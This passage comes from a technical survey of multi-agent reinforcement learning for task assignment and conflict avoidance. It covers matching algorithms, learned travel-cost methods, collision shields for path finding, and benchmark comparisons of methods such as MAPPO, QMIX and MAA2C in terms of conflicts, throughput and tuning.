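| **Agent 2** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Agent 3** | 3 | 9 | 10 |

If each agent heads for its nearest target, agents 1 and 3 both choose A. In STAT, agent 3 would then stand idle. A greedy algorithm avoids this conflict by repeatedly pairing the closest agent and target that remain. It sends agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B, which leaves agent 3 with a 10-metre trip to C and brings the total to 13 metres. The best assignment sends agent 1 to C, agent 2 to B and agent 3 to A, for a total of 11 metres.

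The Hungarian method, which Kuhn published in 1955, finds this assignment without trying all the combinations. It relies on the fact that subtracting the same number from a whole row or column changes every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Subtracting each agent's shortest distance from its row, and then 2 from column C, gives:

| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
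|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Agent 2** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

No number is negative, so any complete assignment that uses only zeros must be optimal. No such assignment exists yet, because agents 1 and 3 both have their only zero at A. The method therefore adds 3 to column A and subtracts 3 from the rows of agents 1 and 3. Agent 1 now also has a zero at C, and the assignment with a total of 11 metres uses only zeros.

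The running time grows with the cube of the number of agents, so doubling the team makes it about eight times as long. The number of possible assignments grows much faster, reaching 2.4 billion billion for 20 agents and 20 targets.

A matching algorithm also breaks ties. In the permutation game, where all scores are equal, it returns one of the $n!$ good arrangements, because a single calculation covers every agent.

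### Total distance or makespan

If agents move one metre per step, the assignment with the shortest total distance has a makespan of 6 steps. Sending agent 1 to B, agent 2 to C and agent 3 to A raises the total distance to 12 metres but cuts the makespan to 5 steps. Which assignment is better depends on whether total distance or the last agent's arrival time matters more.

To minimise the makespan, the algorithm instead sets a limit on distance, deletes all longer trips and checks whether a complete matching remains. In the example, a limit of 4 fails because agents 1 and 3 can then reach only A, while a limit of 5 works. Sinishaw and colleagues measured their language-model agents against this optimum. The learned methods below mostly maximise a sum of scores, so they don't necessarily produce the shortest makespan.

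When agents know all the distances between agents and targets, they may have nothing to learn. In Jin and colleagues' navigation task, every agent can see where all targets and teammates are, so each could run the same matching algorithm on the distances and go to its own target without messages or training. Learning becomes useful when the agents don't know the scores that the matching algorithm needs.

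### Learning how long a trip takes

Pezzetti and colleagues developed a method called SALT for cases where travel times are uncertain. It trains one policy that takes an agent's situation and a target as input, together with an estimate $\hat{\jmath}(s,z)$ of the cost of getting from situation $s$ to target $z$. The Hungarian method then picks the assignment $\sigma$ with the lowest total:

$$\min_\sigma \sum_i \hat{\jmath}\bigl(s_i, z_{\sigma(i)}\bigr)$$

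During training, each agent keeps its target for a whole episode, and some assignments are random so that the estimates also cover unusual trips. After training, SALT repeats the matching at every step, so two agents can swap targets if one is delayed.

Pezzetti and colleagues proved that the minimum total cost, calculated with correct estimates, is an upper bound on the best possible team's cost. If movement is deterministic, the two are equal. Otherwise the bound can be too high, because the calculation assumes that agents can never swap destinations.

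On a grid with seven agents and seven targets, where random errors sometimes changed an agent's move, SALT's average travel time was 23–61% lower than that of standard multi-agent methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and VDN. Four different learning algorithms gave similar results inside SALT, which suggests that the matching mattered more than the choice of learner. In a separate test of team size, SALT learned to bring 99% of agents to their targets in teams of up to 128. MAPPO had not reached 70% with eight agents after two billion interactions with the environment.

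The task suits SALT very well because the theory assumes that agents never affect one another's movement. The only coordination problem left is choosing different targets, which the matching algorithm solves before learning begins.

Pezzetti and colleagues tested SALT in a simulation of deliveries in southern Manhattan, with 2,087 junctions, traffic lights and random congestion. They trained it with 20 vehicles and used it without retraining for fleets of 1 to 100. In the comparison method, vehicles received their targets once, by shortest distance, and then followed the shortest route. SALT's median travel time was 21.3% lower with 100 vehicles and 14.8% lower with one. A single vehicle has no teammate to conflict with, so most of the gain probably came from better routes rather than from the matching.

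### Scores that work for larger teams

In *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a network on small teams and use it on large ones. The network scores one agent-task pair at a time, so it works for any number of agents and tasks. A fixed rule then moves each agent towards its task.

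They compared three ways of turning scores into assignments. The simplest gives each agent its highest-scoring task, even if several agents choose the same one. The linear programme maximises the total score but limits how many agents a task can take:

$$\sum_i \mu_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le u_j$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is what agent $i$ contributes to task $j$, and $u_j$ is the task's capacity. With all contributions and capacities set to 1, this is the one-agent-per-target rule. The quadratic programme keeps the limit and adds a learned score $g_{jl}$ for every pair of tasks that agents work on at the same time:

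$$\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k,l} g_{jl}\,x_{ij}\,x_{kl}$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the ordinary score of a pair. The extra term can discourage sending two ambulances to the same corner of the map, where one could collect two neighbouring victims in turn. To save time, Carion and colleagues solve both programmes approximately by allowing fractional assignments and then rounding them without exceeding any capacity.

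In their first test, ambulances had to pick up all the victims on a 16-by-16 grid. The table shows the average number of steps over 1,000 episodes, after training with only two ambulances and four victims.

| Ambulances, victims | Go to nearest victim | Highest score | Linear | Quadratic | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 14.34 | 13.78 | 11.98 | 11.55 | 10.28 |
| 5, 10 | 13.61 | 12.49 | 10.24 | 9.32 | 7.19 |
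| 8, 15 | 11.80 | 11.06 | 9.71 | 7.85 | – |

"Linear" did better than "highest score" mainly because it ruled out duplicates, which saved about two steps with five ambulances. The quadratic version saved another step but still needed 30% more steps than the best possible plan.

Agents can also learn to avoid duplicates without a built-in limit, but what they learn may not carry over to a larger team. Carion and colleagues also tried a network that sees the whole map when it scores a pair, so it can learn to take other ambulances into account. After training with five ambulances, this network needed 9.84 steps without any limit on duplicates, slightly fewer than the linear version. After training with only two, it needed 13.36 steps for the same task, and with eight ambulances it failed to finish 0.7% of episodes.

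In StarCraft battles, where agents choose which enemy to attack, a target's capacity was its remaining health and an agent's contribution was the damage it would do. This let several agents attack the same enemy but stopped them from wasting shots. With flying units, the quadratic version trained on battles of 15 against 17 and won 72% of games with 60 against 67, compared with 33% for the linear version and 7% for the best hand-written rule. The linear version did better with marines, who get in each other's way. After training with ten on each side, it won 74% of games with 30 on each side, while the quadratic version won 6%. The quadratic version's extra scores for pairs of tasks can evidently capture patterns that stop working when the team grows.

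### Counting later consequences

A matching that is best now can leave the team badly placed for the next decision. Holder and colleagues illustrate this with three agents and three tasks. In the starting state, the scores are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Agent 3** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The best matching gives each agent a task worth 3, for a total of 9. But agent 1's choice also determines the next state, and if it takes task 2, the team can earn at most 3.2 in the step that follows. Repeating the best immediate matching for ten steps earns 37.8. If each agent instead takes the task with its own number, the team stays in the starting state and earns 6 every time, or 60 in total. (It could earn 63 by switching at the last step, though Holder and colleagues give 60 as the maximum.)

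Their method, REDA, replaces the immediate scores with Q-values. Each agent learns the future reward it can expect from taking a task, and the matching algorithm uses these values as its scores. The update is

$$Q_i(o_i, j) \;\leftarrow\; r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(o_i', x_i')$$

where $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are agent $i$'s observations before and after the step, and $x_i'$ is the task that the matching would give it next. An ordinary Q-learner would use its own best next task here, even if a teammate was going to get it. REDA starts by imitating the best immediate matching part of the time, so the agents see reasonable assignments before they learn to improve on them.

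REDA reached the 60 points. Independent Q-learners settled on the tasks worth 3 and ended up in the poor state. COMA's agents avoided that state, but agents 1 and 3 both took task 1.

The larger test had 324 simulated satellites providing internet access to 450 places on Earth. A satellite used 0.2 units of power for each step of work, gained 0.1 for each step of rest, and earned nothing more in the episode once its battery was empty. A full battery held 1 unit, enough for five steps of work in a row. Switching tasks also incurred a penalty. Over episodes of 100 steps, REDA outperformed the other methods by 20–50%.

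The matching algorithm, not learning, guarantees that REDA makes no duplicate assignments. The comparison with HAAL, a planner that also assigns satellites without conflicts but looks only a few steps ahead, better shows what learning adds. HAAL's satellites ran out of power long before the end, while REDA's had learned when to stay idle. Independent learners managed their power but often chose the same tasks. Holder and colleagues didn't test these learners with a matching algorithm added after training, so the results don't show how much REDA's special update contributed.

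The method is also approximate, because the sum of the agents' separate values equals the team's true value only for the assignment that the current policy would choose. For any other assignment, agent 2's value may not reflect how a change by agent 1 would affect agent 2's future.

### A supervisor that assigns one action at a time

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, also put one decision-maker in charge, but without a matching algorithm. They turn the team's problem into a decision process for a single learner, the supervisor, which assigns actions to the agents one at a time in a fixed order. It chooses each action based on the state of the environment and the actions it has already assigned. Once every agent has an action, they all act at once and the supervisor receives the sum of their rewards.

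With six agents and five actions each, the supervisor chooses among 5 options at a time instead of 15,625. But it has to distinguish more situations, because each state of the environment can now come with any of 3,906 lists of zero to five assigned actions. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia expect neural networks to handle many situations better than many actions.

The supervisor assigns movements such as "left" or "brake", and no rule stops it from making incompatible choices. Like the agents that choose in turn, it has to learn to avoid them. In each of three test games, the best of 100 attempts reached or came close to the best possible reward, but the average was much worse. With four cars at a junction, the best reward was −0.34 and the average −1,860. Collisions and long waits both lowered the reward, so it's unclear from the average which was the bigger problem. The experiments included no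 other method for comparison.

### Conflicts on the way to the target

Agents with different targets can still collide or block each other. Researchers study this problem as multi-agent path finding, usually on a grid where two agents may not enter the same cell or swap places. A learned policy gives each agent a probability for moving in each direction or waiting, and a "collision shield" checks the proposed moves before the agents carry them out.

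The simplest shield makes agents wait if their moves would collide. If they keep proposing the same moves, they can block each other forever, which is called a deadlock. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a better shield called CS-PIBT, which is based on an existing algorithm, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), and uses each agent's whole ranking of actions.

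The agent with the highest priority gets its preferred move first. If a teammate is standing in that cell, the teammate inherits the priority and must choose a move immediately. If the teammate has nowhere to go, the first agent tries its next preference. The agents never collide, because all of them can always wait. Drawing each agent's ranking of moves at random from the policy's probabilities worked much better than always putting the most likely move first. Random rankings may help agents escape a blockage they would otherwise keep recreating.

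In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) trained a simple policy for less than five minutes and combined it with this shield. The agents could handle maps where they filled more than 40% of the free space, compared with about 10% for earlier learned methods. However, PIBT alone, which ranks moves by their distance to the target and needs no training, did about as well, so the shield accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers recommend comparing every learned method with PIBT.

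A shield can also make a policy worse. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that CS-PIBT often helped, but it made one large model, MAPF-GPT, succeed less often in mazes with few agents. MAPF-GPT uses its own past actions as input and had never trained with a shield that overruled them. The paper's own policy did well without CS-PIBT. With 192 robots in a warehouse, four rounds of messages per step were enough for it to succeed in 94% of attempts, although the simulator still had to stop about 1,175 conflicting moves per attempt.

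*PRIMAL3* (2026) points out that shields of this kind mainly prevent collisions at the next step and don't ensure progress over time. In a narrow aisle, as in the Bridge game, a shield that acts only when two robots meet acts too late to make one of them wait outside. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) adds a rule to prevent cycles. If the proposed moves would return the whole team to an earlier arrangement, the rule temporarily forbids one of the moves responsible and requires a new proposal.

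Agents can also learn to avoid deadlocks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared learned policies with rule-based methods in simulated warehouses and production halls. In complex, congested layouts, the learned policies did better, especially with centralised training and decentralised execution. In simple layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computing power.

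### What a matching algorithm can't do without

Errors in the scores make a matched team less efficient but don't cause duplicate assignments. In the example with three agents, suppose the learned distance from agent 1 to target C is 8 metres instead of 6. The algorithm then chooses the assignment with a total of 12 metres instead of 11, and each target still gets one agent. The agents can therefore keep learning about travel times, batteries or traffic while they work.

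*A Linear Matching Bandit Approach to Online Multi-Human Multi-Robot Matching* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2026) analyses this situation for robots that work with people. The algorithm starts with no information about how well each human-robot pair works together, and in every round it chooses the matching that looks best under optimistic estimates. Its total loss compared with perfect knowledge grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the total loss and halves the average loss per round.

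The guarantee against duplicates depends on all agents using the same scores. Suppose each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm, and only agent 2's copy contains the wrong distance of 8 metres. Agent 2 then goes to C, where agent 1 is also going, and B stays empty. Holder and colleagues' satellites can avoid a central computer by sharing all their values or by exchanging bids with their neighbours, but both methods require communication. Agents that see different things and have no way to communicate can't rely on matching.

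The algorithm also needs a list of targets, which robots searching a building for objects don't have at the start. They could divide up the rooms instead, but then the algorithm only guarantees that they choose different rooms. Two robots in different rooms may still go after the same object once they both see it through a doorway.

Finally, for tasks that need several agents, *SADCHER* (2025) drops the one-to-one rule and requires the assigned robots to have, between them, all the skills the task needs. This can assign more robots than necessary, so the method then removes robots whose skills the others already cover, starting with the one that has the longest journey. This approach still assumes that each robot can be scored separately. Holder and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply when satellites' beams interfere with one another, because the total reward is then no longer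 the sum of the satellites' individual rewards.

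## Which methods reduce conflicts in measured comparisons

A matching algorithm rules out duplicate assignments. The other mechanisms usually only make conflicts less likely, so researchers have to measure how well they work. Most report a return, a success rate or a win rate, which depends on travel time, exploration and luck as well as conflicts. Cardei and colleagues built STAT, their task-picking environment, to count conflicts directly.

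### Counting conflicts in STAT

In STAT, three to nine agents start at the same point on a grid and must complete 6 to 100 tasks. Every agent sees the full state, including which tasks are free. An agent without a task must choose a free one. If it gets the task, it travels there, works for a fixed number of steps and only then chooses again. Agents can't collide on the way, so the only coordination problem is which agent takes which task. At the first decision, all agents are equally far from any given task, so distance gives them no reason to choose differently.

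Agents that lose a contested task to a nearer teammate stand idle for one step. Cardei and colleagues measure the return, conflicts and idle agents per decision, throughput (completed tasks per time step) and assignment diversity (the number of different tasks that agents hold once conflicts are resolved). The published diversity figures add little because each assignment leads to one completed task, which makes them almost exactly equal to the throughput divided by the number of agents.

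The experiment covered nine configurations and nine methods, with five training runs each. Two methods, DQN and FDQN, use a central learner that chooses for all agents. DQN learns a separate value for every joint action, so it was feasible only in the three smallest configurations. FDQN splits the joint action into parts. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learn values centrally, and MAPPO and MAA2C use a central critic. MAA2C resembles MAPPO but uses each batch of data for only one update. The other two methods are independent Q-learning and IPPO, which is MAPPO with a separate critic for each agent.

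The table shows results for five agents with 12 tasks and for nine agents with 25 tasks on a much larger grid. The numbers of conflicts and idle agents are averages per decision.

| Method | Return, 5 agents | Conflicts, 5 agents | Idle, 5 agents | Conflicts, 9 agents | Idle, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 503.7 | 0.260 | 0.303 | 0.209 | 0.270 |
| VDN | 501.3 | 0.204 | 0.249 | 0.176 | 0.360 |
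| QMIX | 500.1 | 0.210 | 0.284 | 0.173 | 0.365 |
| QTRAN | 492.7 | 0.271 | 0.414 | 0.185 | 0.470 |
| MAPPO | 507.4 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| MAA2C | 506.8 | 0.183 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.171 |
| Independent Q-learning | 487.8 | 0.260 | 0.533 | 0.173 | 0.615 |

MAA2C had the fewest conflicts in all six configurations with five or nine agents. Independent Q-learning left the most agents idle in all nine configurations, although it didn't always have the most conflicts. With nine agents, it had about as many conflicts as QMIX, but each conflict left 3.6 agents idle on average, compared with 2.1 for QMIX and 1.2 for MAA2C. Independent Q-learners therefore tended to crowd onto one task, while a typical MAA2C conflict involved only two agents.

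The table omits IPPO because its results match MAPPO's to the last published digit in seven of the nine configurations, including these two. A central critic may add no information when every agent already sees the full state. The two methods should therefore not count as separate evidence.

### Similar returns with different numbers of conflicts

Cardei and colleagues compared every pair of methods within each configuration, which gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the average returns differed by no more than 1%. Of these pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 at least twofold in idle agents. Nine differed at least fivefold in conflicts, idle agents, or both.

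With five agents and 100 tasks, for example, MAA2C and independent Q-learning had nearly the same average return (6,090 and 6,106), but MAA2C had 0.016 conflicts per decision and independent Q-learning had 0.101. This sixfold difference is far larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Some twofold differences are less clear, and the count of 31 pairs doesn't account for that uncertainty. In the smallest configuration, the 95% confidence interval for DQN's conflicts runs from 0.02 to 0.17.

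A 1% difference in return can also reflect a larger difference in speed. Each agent loses one point per time step unless it completes a task. The reward for a task starts at 30, grows with the number of tasks already done and shrinks slowly over time. Any team that finishes all 12 tasks collects around 600 points before the time penalties. One extra step lowers the return of a team of five by about 5 points, or 1%, but lengthens an episode of about 22 steps by almost 5%. In this configuration, independent Q-learning's return was only 4% below MAPPO's, while its throughput was 13% lower. The returns therefore look so similar partly because of the way STAT adds up its rewards.

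### More agents, more tasks, more space

Cardei and colleagues also varied one feature of the task at a time. Going from three to five agents with the same 12 tasks increased conflicts per decision for every method tested at both team sizes, and the increase was statistically significant for all of them except VDN. MAPPO's conflicts per decision rose from 0.141 to 0.217. Going from five to nine agents with 25 tasks roughly doubled MAPPO's rate, from 0.089 to 0.181.

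The larger teams still finished sooner. With two-thirds more agents, MAPPO's throughput rose by 37%, but its return fell slightly because each additional agent also receives the penalty for every time step. Judged by return alone, the larger team would therefore seem worse.

With five agents, MAPPO's conflicts per decision fell from 0.089 to 0.029 as the number of tasks rose from 25 to 100, because more tasks gave the agents more room to choose differently. On a larger map, conflicts also became rarer in the bigger configurations, probably because agents that travel further finish at more varied times and so choose at the same moment less often.

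### Penalising conflicts

STAT's reward doesn't mention conflicts. To find out whether this explained the differences between methods, Cardei and colleagues retrained three of them with an extra penalty:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda N_{\text{loss}}$$

Here $N_{\text{loss}}$ is the number of agents that lose a contested task in that step, and $\lambda$ is 0 without the penalty and 1 with it. The test used five agents and 12 tasks, and everything else stayed the same. The reported return excludes the penalty, so both versions are judged on task performance alone.

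| Method | Change in conflict rate | Conflict rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | −22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.124 |
| Independent Q-learning | −3.8% | 0.233 |

Return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. The penalty had the largest effect on FDQN, whose central learner can change one agent's choice in response to another's. Independent Q-learners barely improved. This fits the theory, because an agent can learn from a penalty that it lost a task, but not which task its teammates will choose next time.

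The conflict rates in this experiment imply that FDQN started at about 0.10 conflicts per decision, but the main results give 0.26 for the same configuration. The two sets of figures should not be combined, though the changes within the experiment are still informative.

STAT's rule for contested tasks explains much of why the effect on return is small. No agent travels to a task that a teammate is already going to do, and agents that lose a contested task can choose again after one step. An episode with 12 tasks has at most 12 decision moments, since at least one agent gets a task at each. At 0.303 idle agents per decision, FDQN loses at most 3.6 agent-steps out of about 110, and reducing that loss by 22.4% saves less than one agent-step. An idle step lowers the return by about 0.2 points if it only delays that agent's own tasks, and by about 5 if it delays the end of the episode, so the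 expected gain is well under 1% of the return.

The rule may make some conflicts useful. If two agents pick the same task, the nearer one gets it. The conflict wastes one step, but the team can end up with a better assignment than if the more distant agent had taken the task unopposed.

Conflicts can do much more harm without such a rule. In Jin and colleagues' navigation task, an agent that gives way after four steps can arrive eight steps late. Cardei and colleagues didn't test a version of STAT in which agents discover a duplicate only on arrival. Such a test would show how much the rule keeps conflicts from lowering the return.

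### Few conflicts can mean little work

Cardei and colleagues used the multi-robot warehouse to show why a conflict count needs a measure of useful work beside it. They recorded how often a robot tried to move forward and was blocked, and how many deliveries the team made in 500 steps. These are the averages for four robots:

| Warehouse | Method | Blocked moves | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | MAPPO | 2.1% | 4.70 |
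| Tiny | IPPO | 2.9% | 18.53 |
| Small | MAPPO | 0.16% | 0.12 |
| Small | IPPO | 2.27% | 2.71 |

In the small warehouse, MAPPO's robots were blocked one-fourteenth as often as IPPO's, but they delivered almost nothing. The averages are uncertain (IPPO's 95% interval there was 0.8 to 4.6 deliveries), but they still show that robots can avoid one another by not making deliveries.

Results from level-based foraging, where agents may have to lift food together, also show that a low failure rate can accompany poor performance. With three agents and full vision, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed lifts, at 21%, but collected an average of only 0.16 out of 3 pieces of food. MAPPO failed in 56% of attempts but collected an average of 2.96 pieces.

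The ranking of methods also changes between tasks, and no method in these tests was best at coordination in general. Independent Q-learning did badly in STAT, but with two foraging agents it failed in only 19% of attempts, compared with 53% for MAPPO, and had 16% higher throughput, although their returns were almost equal. With three agents and full vision, independent Q-learning collected only about a third of the food.

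### Finding the cause of a low return

A low return doesn't show whether agents made incompatible choices or one of them acted badly. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) propose treating a large gap between agents' return estimates as a warning sign, which can be checked without running an episode. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same return from the same situation. If one estimates 100 and another 20, at least one estimate is wrong, and the agents may be planning for different futures.

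In most of the configurations Gross and colleagues tested, starting states with a large gap between the agents' highest Q-values led to more low-return episodes. They note that their test for failure uses only reward, so it can't establish that a particular failure was a conflict.

The method can also miss the clearest conflicts. In the XOR game, agents that know the joint Q-values both expect a reward of 1, so there is no gap between their expected rewards. They still collide half the time because they break ties at random, without agreeing on who will take which action.

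### What older rankings measured

Most comparisons measure returns or win rates, which are useful evidence about conflicts only if the task demands coordination. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compares nine methods on 25 tasks. It tuned them unusually evenly, searching over each method's settings on one task per environment and then training five runs per task with the best settings. Methods that can't reuse old data received ten times as many training steps as the others.

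The clearest coordination tests were repeated versions of the climbing and penalty games, with 25 rounds per episode. In the climbing game, the best possible return is 275, and a team stuck on the joint action worth 7 gets 175. All nine methods averaged between 170 and 195. In the penalty game, where the best return is 250, all nine got about 50 whenever the penalty for a mismatch was 25 or more, which means they had settled on the safe action. Methods with central information did no better than independent learners, so value decomposition and central critics don't by themselves prevent relative overgeneralisation.

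The methods scored about the same on some other tasks. In cooperative navigation with three agents, QMIX had a return of −127 and independent Q-learning had −133. Scores differed widely in the warehouse tasks, but mainly because rewards there are so rare. VDN and QMIX made almost no deliveries, so we can learn little from the result about how they handle conflicts.

StarCraft is an even weaker test of coordination. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that IPPO, with little tuning, matched or outperformed leading methods with a joint value function. They suggest that IPPO copes well with some of the changes that teammates' learning causes in its environment. Another possible reason is that the battles require less coordination than researchers had assumed. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026),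 in *Certifying cooperation*, recount a later finding that agents can win some of these battles without seeing allies or enemies, knowing only how much time has passed. A high win rate in such a battle can't show that the agents were responding to one another.

Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO more widely, on StarCraft, particle worlds, football and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hanabi is a much stricter test because players depend on one another's hints. MAPPO did well on all four with minimal tuning, which makes it a good baseline. But the results only compare overall performance, so we can't tell from them which part of MAPPO helps agents coordinate.

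### Central and local critics

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a central critic like MAPPO's is that part by comparing actor-critic methods that differ only in the critic. A central critic estimates the value of the joint action from all agents' histories, while a local critic uses only its own agent's history and action.

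They proved that after both critics have learned the correct values for the current policies, the policies receive the same gradient on average. The local critic's value is the central critic's value averaged over what the teammates might have seen and done:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{h_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\bigl[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\bigr]$$

With a central critic, the same averaging happens over many policy updates instead. Even if the critic correctly values the best outcome in the climbing game at 11, the row agent's updates for row 1 still average −6.3 while the column agent chooses at random. Both kinds of critic led to a poor joint action in 50 runs each.

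The second theorem is that updates from a central critic are at least as noisy as those from a local one. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents making breakfast. Cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka are worth 1, and the other combinations are worth nothing. If the second agent picks its drink at random, a local critic always values cereal at 1.5, while a central critic values it at 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. The average is the same, but the central critic gives the first agent a noisier signal.

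In practice, local critics are harder to learn and more likely to be out of date, because their correct values change whenever a teammate's policy changes. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between noisy updates and inaccurate values.

Agents with a central critic and agents with local critics performed similarly in many tasks, including StarCraft. Both versions were tuned with a grid search and usually trained 20 times each. A maze called Cleaner directly tests for duplicate choices. Two agents earn rewards for visiting new cells, and two separate paths lead through the maze, so each agent should take a different one. Agents with a central critic ended up taking the same, longer path, while local critics led to better results. Agents with local critics also found the best solution more reliably in three navigation tasks. A central critic can thus make duplicate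 choices more likely, even though it receives information about what every agent does.

A central critic did improve returns in the warehouses with four robots. In the *Benchmarking* study, replacing IPPO's local critics with MAPPO's central one raised the return from 19.8 to 27.0 in the small warehouse. The same change to another actor-critic method raised it from 6.5 to 10.3. With two robots, there was almost no difference. *Benchmarking* suggests that four robots often get stuck in narrow passages and that each robot sees too little to judge the situation.

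Lyu and colleagues' theorems don't rule out such gains, because they assume critics that have finished learning and evaluate joint actions from histories, while MAPPO's critic estimates only the value of a situation. A central critic seems most useful when it supplies important information that the agents lack, and when inaccurate value estimates are a bigger problem than noisy updates.

### Newer benchmarks with stricter tasks

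More recent benchmarks include tasks that are harder to solve without coordination. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compares 11 methods, with five runs each. Some methods that had performed best in StarCraft or football did worse than standard methods. The table gives average returns for six methods in Spread, a version of cooperative navigation. Values closer to zero are better.

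| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −1,278 | −2,531 | −6,414 |
| QPLEX | −767 | −1,801 | −13,260 |
| CDS | −809 | −1,642 | −6,251 |
| COMA | −1,177 | −2,003 | −6,249 |
| MAA2C | −1,190 | −2,313 | −5,962 |
| MAPPO | −971 | −1,910 | −5,926 |

QPLEX did best with four agents but far worse than the other five methods with eight. MAPPO and MAA2C did best in the largest team. COMA, which did badly in StarCraft, scored better than QMIX at all three team sizes. The returns combine distance to the landmarks with collisions, so they don't show how many agents chose the same landmark.

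CDS builds on QPLEX by encouraging agents to behave differently while they share useful experience. It did slightly worse than QPLEX with four agents, but better with five and eight agents and in all three warehouses. This fits the idea that agents need some reason to differ. But behaving differently from teammates doesn't guarantee a useful division of labour. EOI, which encourages individuality on top of MAA2C, scored −5,817 with five agents, compared with −2,313 for MAA2C alone.

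The study used default settings for the standard methods and the original authors' settings for the others. It reports that preliminary tests with other settings made no significant difference. Still, settings chosen for one task may suit another poorly, so the comparison with QPLEX doesn't isolate the effect of encouraging diversity.

Molinghen and colleagues proved which of their layouts require cooperation. Agents in their grid world must reach exits past coloured laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let a teammate through, but receives no direct reward for doing so. The researchers translated each layout into logical formulas and used a solver to check whether the team could succeed within a time limit without such help. They then trained agents with five methods on layouts that required this help and on layouts that didn't.

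On new layouts, the whole team reached the exits in up to 78.8% of attempts when help was optional, but in at most 0.4% when help was necessary. In the layouts that required help, individual agents still reached an exit up to 29.4% of the time and were rewarded for it. A return that credits partial success can therefore rise while the team almost never completes the task. These results measure whether agents help one another, not how often they make duplicate choices, but they show that agents trained with a shared reward can still fail to learn much of what a task requires.

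### Tuning and repeated runs

Tuning can affect scores more than the choice of method does. In the small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO scored 27.0 in the *Benchmarking* study and 0.12 in Cardei and colleagues' experiment, both after 40 million steps. IPPO scored 19.8 and 2.7, so MAPPO did better in the first study and IPPO in the second. *Benchmarking* tuned both methods for warehouses, while Cardei and colleagues used standard settings. *Benchmarking* also reported the best score during training, while Cardei and colleagues reported the final policy's score, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than two-hundredfold difference in MAPPO's results.

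In STAT, Cardei and colleagues tuned the value-based methods over only two learning rates and two exploration schedules. They didn't tune MAPPO, IPPO or MAA2C, so MAA2C's low number of conflicts didn't come from extra tuning, and tuning might have lowered it further.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of settings in more than 82,000 experiments. They trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, changing one setting at a time. In half of the tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Combining the most helpful settings raised the teams' performance by an average of 52.6%.

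Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because a learning rate that suits one may work badly for another. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses identical settings with teams of three, five and ten agents. Its ten runs per experiment give fairly steady averages, but they can't correct for settings that favour one method. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares three of its learning methods, IPPO, MAPPO and HyperMARL, more fairly. It searches the same range of settings for each and trains every combination five times. It tunes a fourth method, based on VDN, over a different range with only three runs.

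Using too few runs can also make methods appear to differ when they don't. Each run starts from a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the random actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of single agents playing Atari games in which researchers compared averages over five runs. A change with no real effect looked like an improvement in more than half of the comparisons. Most of the multi-agent benchmarks above also used five runs. Large differences, such as the sixfold one in STAT, are still credible, but a lead of a few per cent usually isn't.

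*TANDEM* (2026), which combines central and local critics, compares its methods on 100 new situations but trains each method only once, all from the same seed. The test can show that one trained team is better than another, but more training runs, not more test episodes, are needed to show whether the same method would produce the better team again.

### Rankings and causes

MAA2C and independent Q-learning differ in their critics, learning rules, use of old data and software, so we can't tell from MAA2C's lead in STAT which of these differences reduced conflicts. Central training is probably not the whole explanation, because IPPO trains without a central critic, and with five agents and 12 tasks it still left half as many agents idle as independent Q-learning did.

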